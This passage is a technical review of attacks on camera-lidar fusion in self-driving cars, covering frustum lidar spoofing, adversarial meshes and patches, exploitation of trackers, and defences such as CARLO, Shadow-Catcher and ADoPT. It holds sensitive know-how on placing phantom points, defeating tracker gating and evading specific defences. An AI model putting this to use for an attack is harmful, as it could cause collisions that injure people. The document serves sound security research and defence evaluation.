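In late fusion, the camera and the lidar each have their own detector, and the software then matches their boxes. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, describe a typical rule, which projects the lidar's 3D box into the image and accepts the match if the projected box's IoU with the camera's 2D box exceeds a threshold. Apollo and Autoware use late fusion with hand-written rules. According to Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, such rules are easier to debug than a neural network and make it easy to swap detectors.

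How the fusion software handles a box detected by only one sensor determines what an attacker can exploit. If it requires both sensors to agree, hiding a car from one of them hides it from the planner. If it accepts a box from either sensor, a phantom car in one sensor's detections reaches the planner. If it gives the lidar more weight than the camera, an attacker who controls the lidar data can both hide real cars and insert phantom ones.

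In input fusion, results from one sensor change the input to the other sensor's detector. Some detectors attach image features to the lidar points. Others process only the lidar points in the frustum behind a 2D box from the camera, so if the camera network misses a car, they don't process that car's lidar points.

In feature fusion, separate networks process the image and the point cloud, and later layers combine their features before one detection head predicts the boxes. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, use a simple model to explain why a clean point cloud doesn't protect such a detector. If a are the image features and b the lidar features, each fused feature is

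cᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aⱼ + Σₖ vᵢₖ bₖ

where w and v are learned weights. An attack that changes the image feature a₁ by Δ changes each fused feature by wᵢ₁Δ, whatever the lidar recorded. The damage therefore depends on how much weight the network learned to give the image.

### False lidar points in line with a real car

Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, first tested the sparse phantoms of Sun, Cao and colleagues on four fusion detectors. These phantoms had easily fooled lidar-only detectors, but against three of the four they generally succeeded in less than 5% of attempts, because the image showed no car where the false points were. The exception was EPNet, but nearly 40% of its detections on KITTI are false even without an attack.

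The frustum attack avoids this contradiction by placing the false points in front of or behind a real car, on the same line of sight from the camera. An image contains no direct measurement of distance, so the image of the real car is consistent with a box at either position.

Suppose a real car is 25 m away and the false points produce a box of the same size at 32 m. If the camera is level with the car's roof, the phantom's projection lies inside the real car's and is 25/32 = 78% as wide and as tall. The IoU of the two projections is 0.78² = 0.61, so a late-fusion rule with a threshold of 0.5 would accept the match. Under this rule, the phantom could be up to 10 m behind a car at 25 m, and up to 21 m behind a car at 50 m.

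In one test, 20 false points were added 7 m behind a car that had 238 real ones. Frustum PointNet, a detector that returns one box per frustum, put its box on the false points and missed the car. A random cluster of false points worked about as well as points copied from a real vehicle.

The full study simulated over 75 million attacks on seven detectors, four of which use fusion. Each attack placed up to 200 points between 10 m in front of a KITTI car and 30 m behind it. On all seven detectors, some combination of distance and number of points produced a phantom for nearly every car 15 to 40 m away. At 35 m, some combination also hid about half of the real cars from every detector except EPNet.

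In these figures, a car counted as vulnerable if just one of many combinations worked. An attacker who can't query the detector wouldn't know which one to choose, so attacks on the road would succeed less often than these figures suggest. The results do show that fusion doesn't rule out the attack.

Hallyburton and colleagues also showed that real equipment can put false points where the attack needs them. They aimed a laser over the roof of a car at a VLP-16 lidar and moved a cluster of false points nearer and further along the line of sight. The lidar and the laser were both stationary, and the VLP-16 lacks the timing randomization and fingerprinting of newer sensors.

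### An object that both sensors miss

Late fusion can correct an error in one sensor only if the other sensor is right. Cao and colleagues therefore looked for a shape that neither sensor's detector would recognize. They simulated how the camera and the lidar would each record an object, added up the two detectors' confidence scores, and moved the vertices of the object's mesh by up to 2 cm along each axis to lower the sum.

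The tests placed a traffic cone, a bench or a child's toy car 7 m ahead in 100 KITTI scenes. They used detectors from Apollo and YOLOv3, the image detector included in Autoware. An attack succeeded only if both the camera and lidar detectors missed the object. This happened every time with the cone and bench, and in 91% to 97% of cases with the toy car. Random changes of similar size hid the cone in only 8% of cases, so the attack's success depended largely on optimizing the changes.

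The physical evidence is less complete. In a test without a camera, a real lidar on a car scanned a 3D-printed cube 75 cm wide, and Apollo's detector found it in 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for an ordinary box. The test of both sensors used the cone printed at about a seventh of its size and placed on a paper road. The camera and lidar detectors both missed it at 18 of 20 positions, whereas at least one detected an ordinary cone at 19 positions.

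All three objects are much smaller than a real car because larger ones are hard to print, so the study doesn't show that the method could hide a full-size vehicle. The method also requires access to the detectors. The toy cars still worked in about 75% of cases against other combinations of detectors, but some of these shared a camera or lidar detector with the combination used to make the toy car.

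Adding radar would give the attacker a third sensor to counter. Khan and colleagues cite work by Zhu and colleagues in which objects that interfered with the camera, lidar and radar at once got past redundancy checks.

### A printed patch against six fusion detectors

Cheng and colleagues altered only the camera images, not the lidar data. In one set of tests, they inserted a 2 × 2.5 m patch into the images, on the road 7 m ahead of a car waiting at a traffic light. In the other, they put a 1 × 1 m patch on the back of a vehicle ahead. The table shows the mAP for everything around the car in the road-patch tests, and the target vehicle's confidence score in the vehicle-patch tests. PointAugmenting uses input fusion, the next five detectors use feature fusion, and BEVFormer uses only cameras.

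| Detector | mAP, no patch | mAP, road patch | Target's score, no patch | Target's score, patch on its back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointAugmenting | 72.4% | 71.6% | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| TransFusion | 75.8% | 75.9% | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| DeepInteraction | 80.7% | 80.8% | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| UVTR | 85.0% | 86.2% | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 88.6% | 55.3% | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 82.4% | 35.3% | 0.71 | 0.17 |
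| BEVFormer | 51.9% | 51.4% | 0.96 | 0.10 |

The road patch affected only the two BEVFusion detectors. Both process images with a Swin Transformer, which combines information from distant parts of the image, while most of the others use ResNet, which works more locally. When the researchers retrained BEVFusion-MIT with ResNet, the sensitive areas of the image shifted towards the objects. This supports the idea that the Swin Transformer made the detectors vulnerable, but the researchers compared sensitivity maps and don't report repeating the attack on the retrained detector.

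For BEVFusion-PKU, a misleading image seems to be much worse than no image. The detector's overall score fell by about 4%, from 0.679 with both sensors to 0.649 with lidar alone, whereas the patch reduced its mAP by 57%. The two comparisons use different scenes, but this can hardly explain such a large gap.

The patch on the vehicle lowered the score for every detector. Across the six that use fusion, the average fell from 0.73 to 0.16. This is well below the study's cutoff of 0.3, but the usual cutoff is 0.10 or 0.15. With a cutoff of 0.15, only two of these six, TransFusion and DeepInteraction, would miss the vehicle at their average scores. Part of the drop may also come from covering the vehicle's back, since the study compared it with a vehicle that had no patch.

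Each test used half the frames from a single nuScenes scene to make the patch and the other half to test it, so the results may not hold in other places. The road patch also has a short range: a larger version, 3 × 5 m, reduced BEVFusion-PKU's mAP by 59% at 9 m but by 0.3% at 10 m. For the physical test, the researchers photographed people standing near a printed patch and combined the photos with existing lidar data. The pedestrians' average score fell from 0.67 to 0.22.

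### What recent work adds

Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies from 2019 to 2025 on attacks against perception and found that only a few targeted fusion. They also criticize the lack of real-world tests and the short duration of most experiments. They tested their own attack only in simulation. It combines an infrared laser aimed at the camera with lidar spoofing to create a phantom in both sensors.

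In the 20-degree removal attack of the 2026 ATLAS tests, the fusion detector LoGoNet detected no targets at the IoU that Zhang and colleagues required, even though its camera images were intact. Camera detectors rarely place a box that precisely, so LoGoNet may still have detected some of these vehicles at roughly the right distance.

### How a tracker confirms and drops objects

A tracker links the boxes from successive frames. It predicts where each known object should be next, compares the prediction with the new boxes, and updates the object's position and speed. Hallyburton and colleagues used a Kalman filter, a standard method for this, with a test that rejects implausible jumps. The test calculates

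g = zᵀQ⁻¹z

where z is the difference between the measured and predicted positions and Q describes how large and how correlated such differences normally are. The tracker rejects a box if g exceeds a limit that 99% of genuine measurements should meet. For a single coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, this allows a difference of 1.3 m. A sudden jump of 7 m would fail, but an attacker can move the false points a little further in each frame. The tracker then treats the change as real motion and adjusts its next prediction.

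Trackers also have rules for adding and dropping objects. Suppose a tracker runs at ten frames per second, confirms a new object after three detections in a row, and drops it after five misses in a row. Until it drops a missing object, it assumes the object is still moving at its last known speed. A phantom must last at least 0.3 seconds to be confirmed, and an attack on a car that the tracker already follows must hide it for 0.5 seconds. The printed road sheets of Wang and colleagues, which work for about two frames at 50 km/h, would not produce a confirmed vehicle.

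The table shows this rule's effect over 32 frames, the length of each attack in ATLAS, assuming every frame has the same, independent chance of success.

| Success in each frame | Tracker confirms a phantom | Tracker drops a real car |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 30% | 46% | 5% |
| 50% | 92% | 39% |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The tracker removes nearly all errors from a weak attack, but it can make a phantom that appears in half of the frames almost certain to be accepted as real. Hiding a car that the tracker already follows is harder. An attacker who starts before the tracker has confirmed the car only has to prevent any run of three consecutive detections. If the attack hides the car in 90% of frames, the tracker has a 3% chance of confirming it within 3.2 seconds.

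Real errors are correlated across frames, because an attack that works in one frame usually works in the next. The table therefore understates the chance of five misses in a row, and an average success rate over separate frames isn't enough to predict what a tracker will do.

Hallyburton and colleagues tested the frustum attack on their tracker, which received boxes five times per second. At a simulated intersection, they injected ten clusters of 65 points over two seconds behind a stationary car 35 m away. The tracker accepted eight of the resulting boxes and predicted that a vehicle would hit the victim in just over a second. On a simulated motorway, five clusters in one second made the car ahead appear to accelerate away, which could cause adaptive cruise control to speed up the victim's car.

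The choice of detector helped the attacker here. Frustum PointNet returns only one box per frustum, so the tracker received a box for the phantom but none for the real car. If it had received both, it might have kept tracking the real car.

### Tests that measure braking and collisions

In a closed-loop test, the car's reaction changes what its sensors record next. Cao and colleagues ran such a test in a driving simulator, with Apollo 5.0 approaching a traffic cone at 30 km/h. Apollo hit their altered cone in all 100 runs but stopped for an ordinary cone in all 100 control runs, which shows that it could otherwise handle the situation.

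However, all the runs used the same single-lane road, so they are closer to one situation repeated with small variations than to 100 independent tests. Both detectors also missed the altered cone in every frame, so the tracker had no detections of it to confirm. The result shows that an attack causes a crash when it works on both sensors in every frame, but not what happens when it works in only half of the frames.

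Hallyburton and colleagues also tested Apollo but couldn't change the simulator's sensor data during a run. Instead, they recorded a drive, added false points to the recording, ran Apollo on it, and replayed Apollo's commands in the simulator. Apollo detected a phantom object nearby and made an emergency stop in its lane, which shows that the phantom got through Apollo's fusion, tracking and planning in one scenario. The test wasn't fully closed-loop, because the recorded data no longer matched the car's position once it braked.

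They had also planned to test phantoms behind the target car, but Apollo could barely perform evasive manoeuvres. It hardly reacted even when a car drove straight at it and the software received that car's true position. If a phantom doesn't make such a system swerve, the reason may be a weak planner rather than good protection against attacks.

Neither study took a large set of attacks that fool a detector and counted how many change the driving. The evidence that many wouldn't is indirect: three fusion detectors rejected most sparse phantoms, four of six were unaffected by the road patch, and a tracker would ignore errors that last only a frame or two. Even a lasting error can be harmless, for example if it hides a parked car that isn't in the way.

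All of these system tests used open-source software. In Sato and colleagues' road experiments, a small research vehicle running Autoware braked for a ghost wall. Cheng and colleagues didn't test their patches on a complete driving system, partly because Apollo and Autoware use late fusion and the detectors they attacked don't.

None of these experiments used a commercial self-driving car. Apollo comes closest, since Baidu was already operating robotaxis with it in 2021, but the tests don't show whether those taxis would have reacted the same way. A commercial car may also have a separate emergency brake that uses radar or ultrasound. Cao and colleagues argue that this wouldn't reliably prevent a crash, citing a study in which the emergency brakes of popular car models failed to avoid a crash 60% of the time.

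## Defences and their limits

Fusion rules and trackers filter out some attacks as a side effect. Dedicated defences either look for signs of an attack or change the detector so that the attack does less damage. They must handle attacks that get past protections in the lidar itself, such as random timing and pulse fingerprinting. Kim and Kaur warn that existing defences often fall short. A defence with a high detection rate is of little use if it also flags many real vehicles or fails once an attacker knows how it works.

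### Pulses that pass through a car

A real car stops most of the laser pulses that reach it. If an attacker adds only a few dozen false points, most pulses in that direction still reach the road behind. CARLO, a defence from *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, checks for these pulses. It needs only the point cloud and the detector's boxes, so it works without retraining.

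For each reported vehicle, a fast test considers all points in the frustum that contains the box and calculates

g = points behind the box / all points in the frustum

If 600 pulses enter the frustum, and 60 produce false points while 540 land behind the box, g is 0.9. If 30 of the 600 pass through a real car's windows, g is 0.05. This test takes 5 milliseconds per box, but some results are unclear because points from the road disturb the ratio when a box is slightly misplaced. A slower test divides the box into 25 cm cells and calculates the share that the pulses have crossed. It separated real and fake cars completely in the researchers' data but takes about 100 milliseconds per vehicle. CARLO uses it only when the fast test is unclear, so the average is 8.5 milliseconds.

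On KITTI, CARLO reduced the success rate of attacks using sparse phantom vehicles 5 to 8 m ahead from over 95% to below 9.5%. At least 99.5% of the vehicles it rejected were fake, and the few real ones were at least 40 m away. PointPillars' average precision for cars of moderate difficulty rose from 76.9% to 78.6%, because CARLO also removed ordinary false detections, such as a flower bed reported as a vehicle.

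The researchers also simulated an attacker who knows about CARLO and tries to make the detector draw a smaller box, which would contain less free space. The attack failed, but the simulated attacker could only transform the whole pattern of points at once, which hardly changes the box's size. An attacker who could move points individually might do better.

Hallyburton and colleagues found simpler ways around CARLO. Outside the area close ahead of the vehicle, sparse phantoms succeeded about as often with CARLO as without it. Fewer pulses reach a distant box, so the same number of false points blocks a larger share of those pulses. An attacker can also add points behind a real car to make CARLO reject it. If 200 of a car's 400 points end up behind it, g rises to 0.5. *You Can't See Me* reports that CARLO doesn't stop physical removal attacks and makes PointPillars miss more objects.

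### The empty space behind an object

*Shadow-Catcher* (Hau, Demetriou and colleagues, 2020) presents a check that also works for pedestrians and cyclists. CARLO works poorly on these because their boxes are small. When the researchers applied CARLO's slow test to 60 pedestrians placed 6 m ahead, most boxes contained no free space, even after they had reduced each pedestrian to 60 points. The graph network Point-GNN classified all 60 reduced pedestrians as real, so sparse phantoms can fool graph detectors too.

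Shadow-Catcher relies on the fact that an object blocks the lidar's view of the road behind it. In 120 KITTI scenes, the researchers found such a shadow for 597 of 607 objects. If the lidar is at height H, and the far side of an object of height h is at distance d, similar triangles give the length of the shadow on the road:

l = d · h/(H − h)

Suppose the lidar is 2 m above the road, and the detector reports a car 1.5 m tall and 2 m wide that extends from 6 to 10 m ahead. The shadow should be 10 × 1.5/0.5 = 30 m long, so the road in the shadow should have no lidar points from 10 to 40 m. Lines from the lidar through the car's two nearest corners mark the sides of the shadow, which is 3.3 m wide at 10 m and 6.7 m wide at 20 m.

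KITTI's lidar records an average of 288 points on a 2 × 2 m patch of clear road at 10 to 15 m, and 196 at 15 to 20 m. If the car is fake, the first 10 m of the area a real car would shadow should therefore contain about 2,900 road points. Each false point can replace at most one of them, so an attacker with 200 false points leaves over 90% of the road points in place.

Real shadows also contain a few stray points, for instance from a larger object further back. Shadow-Catcher therefore uses only points within 20 cm above the road, and gives more weight to those near the object and near the centre line of the shadow. It flags the object if the average weight, rescaled from 0 to 1, is above 0.2.

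In tests with 600 fake objects, Shadow-Catcher caught 94% and wrongly flagged 6.9% of real objects. With three real objects in range and independent errors, 19% of frames would contain at least one false alarm. Checking a real car took 4.4 milliseconds on average, and checking a fake one took 20. The paper claims a 2.17-fold speed-up over CARLO, but this compares Shadow-Catcher's worst case with CARLO's slow test alone. CARLO's overall average of 8.5 milliseconds is much closer to Shadow-Catcher's times.

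An attacker who knows about Shadow-Catcher could put points into a real car's shadow so that the car seems fake. A single well-placed point can trigger the first check, because the score is an average. A second step therefore counts the clusters of points in the shadow and measures their density, since fake objects usually have many dense clusters behind them. The researchers calculated that an attacker would need to add at least 200 points to make this second step classify a typical real car as fake. They didn't carry out the attack, and fewer points may be enough if the shadow already contains stray ones.

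Shadow-Catcher's reported effective range is 10 m, because further away an attacker with 200 points could produce a convincing shadow. Newer equipment can add over 6,000 points to an unprotected lidar, more than the 2,900 in the example, so Shadow-Catcher may no longer work even at close range. Kobayashi and colleagues' mirror sheet creates a shadow without a car, so their own defence counts the points inside the box instead.

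### Shadows that no detected object explains

CARLO and Shadow-Catcher check boxes, so they can't find a vehicle for which the detector returns no box. Hau, Demetriou and Lupu (2022), in *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, therefore started from the shadows:

1. The software divides a thin layer at road level into 30 cm cells, in an area 10 m wide and 30 m long ahead of the car.
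2. It groups neighbouring empty cells into shadows.
3. It follows the lines from these cells back to the lidar and collects the points along them.
4. It ignores points inside boxes that the detector has already reported.
5. It groups the remaining points into obstacles and draws a box around each.

In 7,480 KITTI scenes, the method matched 98.4% of the 10,426 labelled objects in this area to a shadow. The reported false positive rate was 11.9%, but many of these detections were real obstacles without a label, such as road dividers and traffic lights. The nearest edge of the new boxes was off by 1.8 m on average. Analysing one scene took 36.5 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels half a kilometre, so the researchers suggest using the method on recordings.

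The researchers simulated hidden vehicles by deleting the labels of real ones instead of running attacks, so all the lidar points stayed intact. This is a fair test for a rooftop object that confuses the detector, but not for a signal attack that erases points. High-frequency removal can erase nearly all the points in a 20-degree sector, on both the car and the road. The method would then find an empty area but no points from which to build an obstacle. An attacker who knows about the method could also add false points to the shadow, a case the researchers left for later work.

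A large empty sector is itself suspicious, and a car could slow down for it without knowing what is there. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* instead tries to recover the lost points from the full light signal the sensor receives.

### Comparison with earlier frames

A real car rarely appears suddenly a few metres ahead. You, Hau and Demetriou (2021), in *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, built 3D-TC2, which uses this fact to detect spoofed objects. A network called MotionNet uses the previous 20 lidar frames to predict whether each cell of a bird's-eye view should now contain a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian, something else or background. 3D-TC2 then projects each detected box onto this map and flags the object if most cells in the box have a different class from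 the one the detector assigned.

With PointPillars as the detector, 3D-TC2 caught 98.6% of fake cars but only 56.9% of fake pedestrians. It also caught 95% of fake cyclists, but MotionNet recognised as little as 1% of the cells in nearby cyclists' boxes on normal data, so a majority rule would probably flag most real cyclists as fake too. The whole process, including detection, takes 24 milliseconds.

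*ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) compares individual points across frames instead of boxes. It estimates how every point moved between frames, shifts the points from ten earlier frames to where they should be now, and overlays the new frame. It then groups nearby points into clusters and discards every cluster that contains an older point. Large clusters made up only of new points suggest an attack.

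False points can spoil the motion estimate by attracting the points of real objects. ADoPT therefore minimizes

L = L_distance + 2 · L_coherence

The first term is small when the shifted points are close to those in the next frame. The second penalizes differences in motion within a cluster, so a few false points can't easily pull a real object apart.

Cho and colleagues compared the three defences on nuScenes. The dense phantoms have up to 200 points and the sparse ones up to 64. The table gives the share of frames that each defence flagged. On clean frames, every flag is a false alarm.

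| Frames | CARLO | 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | ADoPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, dense test | 47.2% | 20.7% | 4.5% |
| Dense fake pedestrian | 48.0% | 56.9% | 95.2% |
| Dense fake cyclist | 49.4% | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Dense fake car | 48.0% | 98.6% | 97.2% |
| Clean, sparse test | 47.9% | 16.6% | 9.3% |
| Sparse fake car | 54.4% | 53.5% | 85.4% |

On nuScenes, CARLO flagged clean frames almost as often as attacked ones, so its alarms were almost uninformative. It did much better on KITTI. Careless reimplementation probably doesn't explain the difference, since two of ADoPT's authors also worked on CARLO. nuScenes uses a 32-beam lidar and KITTI a 64-beam one, so limits that suit KITTI may not suit nuScenes. Cho and colleagues also point out that detected boxes often fit objects loosely. A single wrongly flagged box also makes the whole frame count as a false alarm.

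ADoPT has the best results, but its 4.5% false alarm rate is still high for driving. At ten frames per second, that is an alarm about every two seconds. The researchers also chose different clustering settings for dense and sparse phantoms, but a car wouldn't know which to expect. ADoPT takes 2.1 seconds per frame, and a 0.7-second version keeps about 87% of the detection accuracy. At 50 km/h, a car travels 29 m in 2.1 seconds and almost 10 m in 0.7 seconds.

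Both studies tested phantoms that appear in a single frame, which many trackers would ignore anyway. A phantom that ADoPT misses once becomes part of its history and may look consistent from then on. Cho et al. suggest deleting suspicious points immediately to prevent this, but they did not test it. An attacker could also create the phantom far away and gradually bring it closer. You et al. assume an attacker who knows how 3D-TC2 works, but they did not test an attack designed to evade it. They expect 3D-TC2 to detect when a real object suddenly disappears but to miss an object that stays hidden as the car approaches.

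### Changes to the detector

The paper that introduced CARLO also proposed sequential view fusion, which changes the detector itself. The method arranges the points as the sensor sees them, with one row per vertical angle and one column per horizontal angle. A network uses this view to estimate the probability that each point belongs to a vehicle, and the detector receives that probability along with the point's coordinates. This is meant to keep the detector from neglecting the sensor's view, which was a problem in two earlier designs.

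Sequential view fusion lowered the average success rate of sparse phantoms from 80% to 2.3%. It also lowered AP for moderate-difficulty cars from 76.9% to 74.1% with PointPillars and from 78.6% to 76.6% with PointRCNN. When the researchers optimized phantoms to fool the new network, it gave the phantoms' points an average vehicle probability below 0.2, compared with 0.73 for real vehicles. As in the CARLO test, the attacker could only transform the pattern as a whole. The researchers don't expect either defence to stop a full copy of a real car.

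Adversarial training leaves the architecture unchanged. Zhang and colleagues, who attacked eight lidar detectors, created separate training examples with moved, dropped and added points. To save time, they calculated each example in one step, although their attacks that moved points used 40. They also warn that such training can reduce accuracy on clean data, as it did for GUPNet in the AdvMono3D study. Their method, Balanced Adversarial Focal Training (BAFT), tries to limit this cost by giving more weight to whichever examples the detector currently finds harder. It first calculates

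p_clean = e^(−L_clean) / (e^(−L_clean) + e^(−L_adv))

where L_clean and L_adv are the losses on clean and attacked data, and p_adv is 1 − p_clean. Each kind of data then gets a weight proportional to −(1 − p)² · log p + 0.5. With losses of 1 and 2, p_clean is 0.73, and the attacked data receive about 70% of the total weight. If the detector starts to do badly on clean data, the balance shifts back.

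Training against one kind of attack can make another more effective. To find a car after an attacker has erased points, a detector has to accept cars with few points, and sparse phantoms look like such cars. When the CARLO researchers trained detectors on phantoms, the detectors became worse at finding heavily hidden real cars. The LOT module in the 2026 ATLAS study made removal attacks less successful but injection attacks more successful. On isolated shapes, the defence that worked well against GSDA++ was much less effective against an older attack. Defences may still transfer between attacks to some extent, but a developer shouldn't assume they will.

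Input filters change the point cloud before detection. Zhang and colleagues describe several, including rounding coordinates to the nearest centimetre, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm, keeping a random 95% of the points, and removing outliers. These filters might disrupt an attack that shifts points slightly in an optimized pattern. They should do little against a phantom car, because keeping 95% of the points still leaves about 57 of a 60-point phantom, and a dense phantom contains few outliers. They also cannot restore points that an attack has erased.

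The CARLO researchers tried two filters designed for images on Apollo's bird's-eye-view detector, and neither stopped the phantoms without lowering AP. The 2022 study on shadows cites earlier work on camera-lidar fusion by Cao and colleagues, who found that neither input changes nor adversarial training effectively reduced attack success.

Such improvements are hard to measure because when an attack fools a detector, the detector may be weak or the attack may be unusually strong. *Hi-ALPS* (2025) therefore tests six lidar detectors with increasingly strong perturbations and rates each detector by the level it withstands.

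### Checks by other vehicles

A second vehicle views the same road from another position, so an attack on one vehicle's lidar may not affect the other's. According to Guesmi and Shafique, in one defence nearby vehicles exchange lidar scans and check them for contradictions. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023) reports a complete check between vehicles in 92 milliseconds, within the time of one lidar sweep. It also reports tests of LIFE, which compares camera and lidar detections. LIFE caught about 80% of attacks but had a false positive rate of 26%, partly because either detector can be wrong about distant objects.

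Damanaki, Kapsali and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying 3D Perception via Least-Squares Graphs for Multi-Agent Object Tracking*, tried to correct misplaced boxes instead of flagging them. Their method links all boxes from two vehicles in a graph, then looks for positions that preserve the differences between the boxes and stay close to the other vehicle's estimates. They report tracking up to 23.3% better than existing methods when an attack moves lidar points.

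The correction's equations suggest that it works better for errors that many boxes share. If both vehicles report the same two cars and one of the four boxes is 1 m out of place, the correction leaves that box 0.7 m off and moves the other three by about 0.2 m, even when the accurate vehicle supplies the reference positions. The tracker that follows may explain much of the improvement. Shared data can also carry attacks, as CP-FREEZER showed.

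### Mathematical guarantees

The results so far describe how defences performed against particular attacks. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack below a certain size can change the result. *PointCert* (2023) provides such a proof for networks that classify a single point cloud. For each point cloud, it gives a number t such that the label stays the same if an attacker adds, deletes or modifies at most t points in total. The guarantee is deterministic, whereas some other methods allow a small probability that t is wrong.

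Voting is one way to obtain this kind of guarantee. Suppose a defence divides the points into 100 fixed groups and classifies each group separately, and 60 groups vote for "car" and 40 for "pedestrian". Adding or deleting a point affects only one group, so it can change at most one vote. After nine such changes, "car" still leads by at least 51 to 49, so the guarantee covers nine points. To cover the attacks in earlier sections, it would have to extend to at least 60 points for a sparse phantom and over 6,000 for the newest laser equipment.

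A guarantee for a classifier doesn't cover a detector, which also has to decide whether and where an object exists. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) cites two certified defences for systems with several inputs. COMMIT covers sensor fusion under semantic attacks, which change the scene in a meaningful way, and MMCert covers multi-modal models. A proof for one set of changes doesn't extend to others, so a guarantee against a rotated car wouldn't cover thousands of injected points.

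### Which defence works against what

The first two columns of the table below summarize the experiments and their limits. The last two columns are mostly inferred from the data each defence needs, because few studies tested graph or single-image detectors.

| Defence | Phantoms | Hidden vehicles | Graph detectors | Single-image detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | Sparse cars close ahead | No, and it may reject real cars | Yes | Only if the car also has lidar |
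| Shadow-Catcher | Up to 200 points, within 10 m | No | Yes | Only if the car also has lidar |
| Unexplained shadows | No | Yes, if their points remain | Yes | Only if the car also has lidar |
| 3D-TC2 | Cars that appear suddenly | Perhaps, if they vanish suddenly | Yes | Only if the car also has lidar |
| ADoPT | Objects that appear suddenly | No | Yes | Only if the car also has lidar |
| Sequential view fusion | Sparse cars | Not tested | Probably, after retraining | No |
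| Adversarial training | Those similar to the training examples | Those similar to the training examples | Probably | Yes, with attacked images |
| Input filters | Scattered false points at best | Perhaps, if points only moved slightly | Yes | Only with filters for images |
| PointCert | No, classification only | No, classification only | No | No |

Lidar could also help defend against attacks on a camera. If a printed sheet on the road makes a single-image detector report a car, laser pulses should pass through the space where the car is reported and reach the road behind it, which CARLO's test could detect. The same test might also reveal when the camera detector has placed a real car at the wrong distance. The CARLO experiments include neither use.

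The car also needs a rule for what to do when a defence flags an object as fake. If it ignores the object, every false alarm hides a real vehicle from the planner, and an attacker can exploit this by making real cars look fake. If it brakes to be safe, the attacker's phantom object has worked. You et al. recommend putting collision avoidance first when their check may be wrong, which protects passengers from a hidden car but leaves them exposed to sudden braking.
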